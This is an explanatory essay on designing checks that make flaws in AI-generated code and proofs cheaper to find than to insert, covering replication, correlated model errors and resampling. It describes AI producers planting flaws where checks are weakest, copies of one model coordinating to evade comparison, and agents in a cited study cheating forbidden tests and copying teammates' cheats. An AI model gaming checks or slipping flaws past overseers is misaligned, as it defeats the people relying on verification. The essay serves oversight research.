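# Design measures that make flaws in AI-produced work cheaper to detect than to insert

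## Why a flaw can be cheaper to insert than to find

AI systems now write software, mathematical proofs and research papers, often faster than anyone can read them, and somebody has to decide whether the work is fit to use. The producer is the AI system that did the work, and the checker is the person, program or other model that judges it. A flaw is a defect, accidental or deliberate, that makes the work fail its purpose. Inserting a flaw can take much less effort than finding it, because a producer can spoil a large program by changing one character, while the checker may have to read the whole program to find the change. The checker has a verification advantage when it needs less effort to find a flaw than the producer needs to get one past the check. Engineers and mathematicians try to create this advantage in several ways, such as having separate systems redo the work, splitting it into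 small steps, or requiring evidence along with the result.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents a theoretical model, not a measurement, in which the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and on how long the consequences take to show.

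Suppose a company asks an AI to write a filter for its access logs, which record who opened which file and when. An investigator enters a start and end time, and the filter should return every entry from that period, both ends included. But the AI's code checks that an entry is stamped *before* the end time, rather than *at or before* it, so a search ending at 17:00:00 omits any entry stamped exactly 17:00:00. The code raises no error, and the list it returns looks complete.

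In most programming languages the flaw is one missing character. How hard it is to find depends on what the tester knows. If a tester tries random times across one day, to the second, each entry has a 1 in 86,400 chance of hitting the end time, and it takes about 259,000 entries to have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. A tester who thinks of trying the end time needs one entry. A tester who doesn't know that both ends count can't recognise the flaw however many entries they try, because plenty of correct code leaves out the end point. That tester lacks a specification, a precise statement of what the work must do.

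### One bad case against every case

Plenty of work is easy to check. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives the standard example of recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product, which is practically impossible, although checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Other tasks are as hard to check as to do, or harder. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that anyone can propose a new diet in a moment, while testing it on a population takes years.

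"This program has no exploitable flaw" is hard to confirm because it is a claim about every input. One failing input refutes it, and anyone can confirm the refutation by running the program on that input. To confirm the claim itself, the checker has to cover every input or find an argument that does. In complexity theory, a yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and to co-NP if every "no" has one. For a program with bounded inputs and running time, and outputs that a computer can quickly mark right or wrong, "does it contain a flaw?" is an NP question because the failing input is the short proof. "Is it free of flaws?" is the co-NP counterpart, and nobody knows a way to supply short proofs of "yes" for all such questions. Without the bounds, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves as intended.

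Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. According to VentureBeat, the search campaign cost roughly $20,000, and the run that found the flaw cost under $50. Nobody could have chosen to pay for that run alone, because nobody knew beforehand which one would succeed. Even the full campaign did not establish that OpenBSD has no other flaws.

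### The exchange between Wentworth and Christiano

People who hope to delegate work to AI systems would like checking work to be generally easier than producing it. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), disputed this general rule in a 2022 LessWrong post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argued that people take the intuition from problems in NP, but NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easier in general. His counterexample was the halting problem. Writing a program that halts is trivial, but no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program halts.

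Paul Christiano replied in the comments that most people get the intuition from ordinary life, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He thought the halting example depends on borderline cases. If a customer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, checking the height would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. Someone who asks for a halting program can likewise reject one that halts only if arithmetic contains a contradiction.

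Wentworth answered that the difficulty really comes from having an adversary. A producer working against the checker will look for flawed work that seems clear-cut, and sending back doubtful cases won't catch that work. He added that reviewing papers is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem.

Christiano agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can focus on one spot while the defender has to cover everything. But he thought delegation needs only a meaningful probability of catching a flaw. He also proposed that people use AI systems to search for flaws and then judge what those systems report, since it is very hard to tell whether code has a security problem but quite easy to confirm a *correct claim* that it has one. He asked for a counterexample, a vulnerability that stays hard to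 confirm after someone has pointed it out. The entries he had seen from a contest in writing innocent-looking but malicious C programs didn't qualify, because laypeople could follow the trick quickly once they had an explanation. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such counterexamples even if they were common. Christiano had an answer to that, at least for software, since whoever claims a vulnerability can settle the dispute by carrying out the attack.

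Wentworth's example shows that no general law makes checking work easier than producing it, but a checker can still respond by refusing work that is hard to check. Another commenter gave the example of a semiprime, the product of two primes. Making one is easy, while recognising one may mean factoring a huge number. But the maker knows the factors, so the checker can avoid the difficulty by requiring them along with the number. A further commenter made the same point about code, noting that no algorithm can settle in general whether a program computes a given function, but a computer can easily check a *proof* that it does.

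Christiano's reply establishes less than it may seem to, because easy confirmation of reported flaws helps only if something reports them. As one participant objected, an AI that keeps pointing out problems never lets anyone know that none are left. How much this matters depends on how many missed flaws the user can tolerate. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argued that a single property that is both essential to safety and hard to verify is enough to prevent handing over alignment work. Some commenters objected that he had switched from "verification is easier than generation" to the much stronger "verification is easy", which Christiano's position doesn't require. That objection seems fair. But "generation" in this debate mostly means producing *good* work, whereas what matters for a flaw is how hard it is to produce *bad work that passes*, which may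 be far easier.

Experiments with recent models mostly support the distinction between searching for a flaw and confirming one. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 real code changes that had each introduced a defect, which maintainers repaired after a median of 88 days. They gave the original tasks to eleven models. On average, the models completed the task 60.7% of the time, but did so without introducing the defect only 14.8% of the time. Five of the models then received a description of the defect and repaired it in 91.2% of cases. All eleven models had missed one defect that needed only a one-line fix.

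That experiment tests foresight while writing. *RXSynth* (Eslamloo and Roy, 2026) comes closer to the checker's task. Eslamloo and Roy showed models a single Java method and asked whether it was the faulty or the repaired version. The stronger models answered correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When shown both versions side by side, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the faulty one in about 98% of cases. Eslamloo and Roy attribute the difference to the extra information in the pair, since a repair reveals what the developer meant to prevent. They decline to conclude that producing is inherently easier than detecting.

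Their results also show that checks can raise false alarms by marking sound work as flawed. When the stronger models looked at one method alone, they correctly cleared only 41.2% of the repaired methods. False alarms matter when interpreting *Broken by Default* (2026), in which models reviewing their own code recognised 70 of 89 vulnerabilities that an automated solver had proved to exist. A model can therefore spot on review what it failed to avoid while writing. But all 89 samples were flawed, so a model that flagged every sample would have scored 89 out of 89.

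### A simple cost model

A checker wants to keep the chance that a flaw gets through below some level *p*, say one in a hundred. *V* is the amount of resources this takes, and *A* is the least a producer would need to get one flaw past the same check with probability *p*. The checker has a verification advantage at that level when *V* is smaller than *A*. A measure helps if it lowers *V* or raises *A*.

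A plain search shows why the checker starts out behind. Say the work has *n* places where a flaw could sit, examining one place costs *c*, and an examination notices a flaw that is there with probability *d*. One pass through everything costs *nc* and leaves a flaw undiscovered with probability 1 − *d*. After *m* independent passes the flaw survives with probability (1 − *d*)^*m*, so the checker needs about ln *p* / ln(1 − *d*) passes, and

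*V* ≈ *n* × *c* × ln *p* / ln(1 − *d*).

If each pass has a one in two chance of catching the flaw (*d*) and the accepted chance of missing it is one in a hundred (*p*), the checker needs seven passes, or 7,000 examinations for a work with 1,000 places. Changing one character takes the producer the same effort however long the work is. Design measures can help the checker by reducing the number of places to check, the effort each examination takes, or the chance that an examination misses a flaw. The formula assumes that each pass misses flaws independently, which is often untrue. If every pass has the same blind spot, more passes won't find a flaw there. Catalini and colleagues warn of false confidence for this reason when AI systems check other AI systems.

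The producer's expected cost of inserting a flaw depends heavily on what happens after a failed attempt. If each attempt costs *g* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost of one success is *g*/*p*. If getting caught adds a penalty *L*, the expected cost rises by *L*(1 − *p*)/*p*. When *p* is one in ten, the producer can expect ten attempts and nine penalties for each success. Christiano's "meaningful probability of being caught" is therefore good protection when *L* is large, but almost none when the producer can quietly try again.

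The cost of checking rises steeply as checkers find more flaws. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of 20 software repositories, listed 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months, and had AI agents look for them. Moving GPT-5.6 Sol from low to high reasoning effort raised the share found from 11.4% to 20.8%, and the cost from $276 to $1,185. The first eleven percentage points cost about $24 each and the next nine about $97 each. The choice of checker mattered as much as the effort. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna found 17.3% for $131. These shares understate what the agents found, because a panel of models judged 84% of the findings outside the list to be real bugs. Wrong arithmetic and wrong comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings, against 10% of the maintainers' fixes. This is mildly encouraging for the log filter because it suggests that agents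 tend to report bad comparisons, though it doesn't show how many they miss.

The effort of checking also depends on the length of the work and on how many readers repeat the check. In the model in *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI, the effort of a check can grow faster than the length of the work, and production and checking share a fixed budget. If checking uses far more resources than production, making production more efficient hardly increases the amount of verified work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) observes that an author structures an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. Effort spent up front can therefore save many times as much effort later. Wei gives the example of a programming exercise, where each new solution takes only moments to check once someone has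 written a thorough set of tests.

### Accidental, learned and deliberate flaws

Flaws are often accidental, although the model treats the producer as if it were trying to get them through. An accidental flaw takes the producer no effort, so a measure that only makes cheating harder has no effect on it, and everything depends on *V*. In the log filter, such a flaw would come from an AI model following the common habit of leaving out the end point. Because the flaw wasn't designed to escape the check, even a random sample has some chance of catching it. It can still go unnoticed, since the filter returns a wrong answer without raising an error. Patel and colleagues found that models completed the task and avoided the defect in 18.5% of cases where the defect raised an error, and in 12.5% where the program just returned a wrong answer.

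Learned flaws come from training, because a model rewarded for passing a check will drift towards whatever passes. Wei is optimistic about this. He argues that people have managed to optimise virtually anything they can measure, so he expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. But where work can pass the check without serving its purpose, the same optimisation can produce what Catalini and colleagues describe as output that satisfies measurable proxies while violating unmeasured intent. Training is more likely to instil a flaw that the check misses every time than one it misses at random, because with random misses sound work still passes more often. Suppose the tests for the log filter take their expected results from an older tool that also dropped the last entry. The correct comparison then fails and the wrong one passes, so the model learns the flaw, and running those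 tests again on delivery won't catch it.

When a flaw is deliberate, the producer, or someone steering it, can put it where the check is weakest. Researchers also plant such flaws to test a checker. A reassuring detection rate (the share of flawed items that a check catches) for ordinary accidents may mean little for flaws placed with the check in mind. The harm differs too, because the accidental version of the filter loses one second's entries from a search, most of them of no interest, while the deliberate version loses the one entry that somebody wanted to hide. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports on a game in which older models planted and spotted flaws in short programs. General ability helped the planters more than the checkers, though even the strongest planters had a success rate barely above 50%.

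One extra test at the end time would expose the filter's bad comparison, however it got there. If the flaw was accidental, that test is more or less enough. But a model in training can still learn to exploit whatever the tests leave out, and an adversary who can read the tests will put the next flaw somewhere they don't cover.

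## Independent replication by separate models

To find the flaw in the log filter, a tester needs an input that exposes it and the correct output for that input. Independent replication largely removes the second need. The checker gives several models the same specification, keeps them from seeing one another's output, and has a program compare the results. If three models write the filter and one version drops the entry stamped 17:00:00, the program flags that entry, and someone reads the specification to decide which version is right. The checker doesn't have to suspect the end time beforehand, but the test entries must include one stamped with that time.

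Engineers proposed the method in 1978 as N-version programming, where N is the number of versions. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe two early uses. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. In railway signalling around Gothenburg, the lights turned red when two programs disagreed. Other designs use the answer that the majority of versions give. Such a vote fails when most versions share an error, but a comparison that triggers an inspection can still catch the error if one version differs from the rest.

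### Comparing the results

Differential testing means running two or more programs on the same inputs and looking for differences in their outputs. A computer can generate millions of inputs, and nobody has to work out the correct outputs. However, the test misses an error when all the programs give the same wrong output. Knight and Leveson mention two earlier experiments whose designers assumed that matching outputs were correct, so a mistake common to both versions could have gone unnoticed.

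Correct versions sometimes disagree too, which causes false alarms. In an earlier study, programs that calculated the same quantity in a different order got slightly different answers, and some looked faulty as a result. Knight and Leveson therefore gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers to limited precision. Tasks with several right answers are harder still. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, dropped six programming problems from their test of language models for this reason.

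Writing and design tasks nearly always have several right answers. Two sound database designs may share almost no components, and two research summaries can reach the same wrong conclusion in different words. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared models' mistakes only on multiple-choice questions, because existing measures of text similarity are affected by syntax and style. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) needed a panel of five language models to grade replies to science questions that had no answer options. A checker can ask for a result that is easier to compare alongside the prose, such as an estimated effect or a yes-or-no conclusion, but the comparison then covers only that result.

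### How much a second version helps

Suppose each of two versions fails on a random input with probability *p*. If the failures are independent, both versions fail together with probability *p*². If the failures have correlation *r*, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the versions always fail together, then

P(both fail) = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term is the covariance of the two failures. If a failure is scored as 1 and a success as 0, each version's score has variance *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.01, the probability that both versions fail is 0.0001 when *r* is 0 and about 0.0031 when *r* is 0.3. This fairly modest correlation therefore makes joint failure only about three times rarer than failure of a given version, instead of the hundred times rarer it would be under independence.

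With the same numbers, when the first version fails, the second also fails with probability *p* + *r*(1 − *p*), which is 1% without correlation and about 31% at *r* = 0.3. Comparing their outputs would therefore expose at least 99% of the first version's failures without correlation, but at least 69% at *r* = 0.3. The detection rate may be somewhat higher because two failing versions can give different wrong outputs, which the comparison would also report.

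Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why program failures should be correlated even when the programmers never communicate. They defined θ(*x*) as the share of all the programs people might write to a specification that fail on input *x*. Two programs chosen at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in practice, this is *p*² plus the variance of θ, where *p* is the mean of θ. Independent failures would give *p*², so failures are independent only if every input that occurs in practice is equally hard.

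Suppose no program fails on 98% of inputs, and half of all programs fail on each of the other 2%. A single program then fails with probability 0.01, as before. But two programs fail together with probability 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, which is fifty times what independence predicts, and *r* is about 0.5. If one program fails, the input must be one of the hard 2%, so the other program has an even chance of failing too.

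*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) describes a way around this. If the checker forces the versions to differ, say by requiring different programming languages or algorithms, each development method has its own θ, and the covariance between the two θs replaces the variance. Inputs that are hard under one method may be easy under the other. If the troublesome 2% for the first method doesn't overlap with the second method's, the two versions never fail together, which is better than independence. Littlewood and Miller present this as a theoretical possibility, and people have to measure how close a given pair of methods comes to it.

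### The 1986 experiment and its repetition with AI agents

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss the work with each other. The program decides from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and each test produces 241 true-or-false results. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million more, and counted a failure whenever any result differed from the result of a reference program, which had been through several million tests.

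The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student allowed for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistakes they described to a weak grasp of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

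Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the result. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of misstating what the experiment had done. The data still show that replication can help. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that groups of three programs deciding by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were considerably worse than some single programs.

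In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed in the million tests that followed. Two or more versions failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Where the specification called for the smallest circle containing three points, many versions used the circle passing through all three, which can be larger. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in code from several companies' models.

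Ron and colleagues regard their results as strong evidence for the method, because majority voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting a single bad version, which accounted for 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures and will always lose to two sound versions. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting did much less to prevent failures from shared errors, and the worst groups still failed on 419 tests. Replication therefore protects well against an unusually poor piece of work, but much less well against a mistake that many producers make.

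Nogueira and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, using twelve models, 224 programming problems and five languages. Voting among five versions raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independence would have given. When all five versions came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Among ways of forcing diversity, changing the programming language made a smaller difference than changing the model, and changing the instructions made hardly any. Failures were even more alike on edge cases such as maximum and minimum values, so voting is less likely to catch the log filter's flaw, which occurs exactly at a boundary.

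### Shared errors across language models

The two experiments with AI-written programs covered only 23 and twelve models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% at random.

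Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often in their errors. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A checker who picked those two models for variety and compared their answers would have missed almost all the errors they made on the same questions.

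Newer models show the same pattern. Chen measured an average correlation of 0.46 between the errors of 15 recent models on a mix of easier tests, and 0.38 on a harder one. The tests were question-answering tasks, so the numbers don't carry over directly to code, but they suggest that the 0.3 in the formula above is not pessimistic.

Correlations between pairs don't determine how often a larger group fails together. If three versions each fail half the time, independently, all three fail together one time in eight. If the third instead fails exactly when the first two both pass or both fail, every pair is still uncorrelated, but all three fail together one time in four. In Chen's data, all 67 models in a larger pool failed together on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size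 of the gap is uncertain.

Adding more voters doesn't solve this. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical paper, models interchangeable voters and gives each case its own probability of a wrong vote. It proves that as the number of voters grows, the majority's failure rate approaches the share of cases where a voter is more likely to be wrong than right, plus half of any cases that are exactly even. More votes reduce the effect of chance, so in cases where each voter is more likely to be wrong, the majority becomes more certain to be wrong too.

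Inspecting disagreements can catch many more errors than majority voting, but it takes more work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong, some model had given the right answer. A checker who looked into every disagreement would have had a chance to find it. With 15 models, though, a single dissenting answer would trigger an inspection, and many inspections would find that the majority was right.

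Similarity also matters when a model does the comparing. Goel and colleagues measured how alike two models are by taking their agreement, subtracting what two independent models of the same accuracy would show, and dividing by the most that could remain:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after adjusting for differences in accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model's answers as right 71% of the time and a more accurate Llama model's 67% of the time. The likely reason is that a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one, as Kim and colleagues found. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable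 models made more similar mistakes. If that continues, better models will make fewer errors, but a second model will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

### Keeping the replicas apart

Errors can also spread between replicas that can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by using a trick that their instructions forbade. An honest agent could fail the test or report it.

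When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% did, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time.

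This is strong evidence for giving each replica its own workspace and hiding the others' submissions and scores from it. Using a new agent for each task also helps. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on the next problem, but fresh agents that took over with only written notes cheated at a rate of 39%, close to the 32% rate for agents with no such history.

Isolating the replicas also stops them from sharing useful information. In Vaid's networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds when honest agents sent warnings, compared with 30% without warnings. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 partly because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication was an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. A reasonable compromise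 is to let each replica send questions and warnings to the checker, who can correct the specification for all of them. Knight and Leveson did this by e-mail with their students.

Isolating replicas also does not help when they all have the same incentive. Vaid found that 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. 4 of 68 cheated without that sentence and with nothing from teammates to copy. Replicas that all receive such a sentence can learn the same flaw without any contact.

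### What it costs and what gets through

Replication with *n* versions costs about *n* times as much as producing the work once, plus the comparison and the time people spend on disagreements. When people wrote the versions, this expense confined the method mostly to safety-critical systems. Knight and Leveson's students each spent about 48 hours on a program of a few hundred lines. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and that people have started experimenting with the method again. Littlewood and colleagues note that the specification still has to be written only once, though it needs more care because any ambiguity can make sound versions disagree. Differential testing can also save some of the effort of checking each version separately.

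The money spent on running several models might be better spent elsewhere. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, no combination of models was more reliable under voting than the best model alone, so they recommend testing the strongest single model before paying for several. That advice is sound for someone who wants the best output, but it applies less to a checker who wants to know when the output is wrong, because using one model alone gives the checker no disagreements between models to investigate.

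An ambiguous specification is the most serious gap, because every replica starts from it. Suppose the investigator asks for entries "between 09:00 and 17:00" and means to include both ends. If all the models follow the common programming habit of leaving out the end point, their filters will agree and all be wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that a group of models of any size judges the work against a specification it did not write and cannot question. One remedy is to replicate the specification too. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which engineers independently wrote two specifications in a formal language and compared them before anyone wrote the program. This would help with the filter only if the two specification writers had separately asked the investigator about the end time.

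The fact that models come from different companies is weak evidence that they fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that companies train on overlapping public text, build on common base models or on each other's outputs, and test against the same benchmarks. A checker can measure how correlated the models' failures are on problems with known answers, and should do so again whenever a model changes. But such measurements can't support claims of extreme reliability. According to Littlewood and colleagues, showing with 99% confidence that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses takes about 46,000 uses without a failure. If two versions each fail once in a thousand uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million, and confirming that directly would take about 4.6 million uses without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of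 Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical systems require.

Replication makes it much harder for a producer to slip in a deliberate flaw, provided that the producer controls only one version. A planted flaw that changes the output will stand out unless the other versions share it. The producer's safest choice is therefore a mistake that other models often make anyway, like the missing end point. This kind of flaw also looks the most innocent. If the producer controls several versions, the protection largely disappears. Copies of one model can coordinate without exchanging messages, since the same model with the same instructions tends to make the same choices, so repeated draws from a single model are a poor substitute for separate models. Mathematicians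 can apply replication to the checker instead, by running one proof through several independently written proof kernels, the small programs that accept or reject proofs.

Finally, comparison can reveal a flaw only on the inputs that are compared. Random entries seldom hit the filter's end time, however many models wrote a version. Replication makes each test take little effort, so running a million may be feasible, but they can all still miss a flaw that depends on a rare combination of conditions. Running every version in live use, as on the A310, closes this gap because the comparison then covers each input that occurs. The user must then run *n* programs for as long as the system is in service, and decide what happens when they disagree and nobody is there to look.

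## Resampling suspicious outputs

Having several models do every task multiplies the cost of production. Resampling costs less because the checker requests extra versions only when an output looks suspicious, usually from the same producer. First, a scorer, which can be a program or another model, rates how likely each output is to be flawed. If the rating passes a threshold, the checker gives the producer the same task several more times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so each new output, or draw, can differ. The checker can then compare the draws and look into any difference, take a vote among them, or replace the suspicious output with a new one.

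Suppose the scorer flags the log filter because no test covers the end time. The checker samples four more versions of the filter and runs all five on an entry stamped 17:00:00. If some return the entry and others omit it, someone reads the specification to decide which behavior is correct. If all five omit it, the comparison doesn't reveal the flaw.

### What it costs and what it can expose

If the scorer flags a share *f* of all outputs and the checker makes *k* extra draws for each, production costs

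1 + *f* × *k*

times as much as before. Flagging 5% of outputs and drawing four more of each makes production 1.2 times as expensive, whereas five versions of everything would make it 5 times as expensive. Scoring every output costs extra, as does the time people spend on differences.

Say a flaw appears in a share *q* of independent draws for the same task. Then

P(all *k* new draws contain the flaw) = *q*^*k*.

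If the producer inserts the flaw with probability 0.5 on each draw, four new draws have a 94% chance of including at least one without it. At a probability of 0.9, the chance falls to 34%, and if the producer inserts the flaw every time, resampling reveals nothing. Resampling also can't expose flawed outputs that the scorer doesn't flag, so if the scorer flags 60% of them, resampling can expose at most 60%, however many draws the checker takes.

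Putting an average *q* into the formula overestimates how many flaws resampling will expose. Suppose half of the flaws a checker faces appear in every draw and the other half in one draw out of five. Four draws would expose none of the first half and almost all of the second, or about 50% of the total, but the formula gives 87% for the average *q* of 0.6. Flaws that reach the checker also tend to have a high *q*, since a flaw that turns up in most draws is more likely to be in the first one.

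The formula assumes that draws are independent, which seems reasonable for repeated draws from one model. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed five separate runs of a small Llama model, each with 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. The model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed from run to run. The main limit on resampling is therefore how often *q* is close to 1.

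### Disagreement as a sign of error

Researchers first sampled models repeatedly to improve their answers. In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency voting, in which a model works through a problem several times and a program returns the most common answer. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), the method rests on the premise that several lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while errors lead to different wrong ones.

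Voting needs answers that a program can match exactly. For free text, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023, which measures how much the *meaning* of a model's answers varies. A language model sorts the draws into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If *p*ᵢ is the share of draws in group *i*, *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula as

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

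Ten answers that all mean the same thing give an entropy of 0. If seven mean one thing and three another, the entropy is about 0.61, and ten different meanings give 2.3. A high value suggests the model is making something up. Calculating entropy for every output takes a lot of compute, as *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes, because each output needs its own set of samples. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes an estimate that needs less compute and applies a simple classifier to the model's internal state. An estimate like this could serve as the first scorer, with resampling reserved for the outputs it flags.

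Programs are easier to compare because a computer can run them. When a task has only one right output for each input, two programs that give different outputs can't both be correct. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, based a measure on disagreements between a model's programs for the same task. On an average task, it identified about two-thirds of the incorrect programs, with no reported false alarms.

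Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, reports a similar figure for a stronger model. Ku drew five answers from GPT-5 to each of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. All five matched on 92.8% of the questions. The first answer was wrong on about 28 questions, and a majority vote corrected 18 of those without making any right answer wrong. Ku calls the errors of such models deterministic, but these 18 were not, since the answers varied between samples. A checker who looked only at the roughly 75 questions where the answers differed would have seen at least 18 of the about 28 errors.

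### When the model repeats its mistake

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that vary between samples from those they call self-consistent, where the model's default answer and 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer. They measured detection by the chance that a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. For one Llama model on science questions, semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, scored 0.88 on varying errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The score below 0.5 makes sense because a model's samples often vary a little even when its default answer is right. Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent ones.

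High agreement between samples can therefore be a poor reason to trust an answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 draws per question. On hard science questions with four options, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of draws in 77% of cases, and the answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement cases. Part of the agreement came from an option's position in the list, so a checker may learn more by shuffling the input before each redraw than by repeating it exactly.

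GPT-4.1 is an old model that doesn't work through a problem at length before answering. Models that do are right more often, but their remaining errors are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on one mathematics test, the chance rose from 30% to 49%. But the share of problems on which a model answered correctly less than half the time fell from 37% to 14% on average. Someone checking a reasoning model's work therefore has fewer flaws to find, but resampling will probably expose a smaller share of them.

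As with votes among separate models, more votes make the outcome worse when the most common answer is wrong. In the runs that Bay and Yearick analysed, the right answer appeared among the 256 draws for 88% of problems, but the vote picked it for only 45%. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found that voting over 64 draws reduced a small Qwen model's chance of being right on 56.6% of a set of hard science questions. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9%, because the gains on the other questions were larger.

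Bahuguna also tested a procedure close to the one described here. The model first answered each question eight times, and went on to 64 draws only when fewer than three-quarters of the first eight agreed. Accuracy was 36.8%, practically the same as with 64 draws for every question, and the model used 63% as many draws. Resampling only the doubtful cases thus preserved the benefit of resampling, though that benefit was small.

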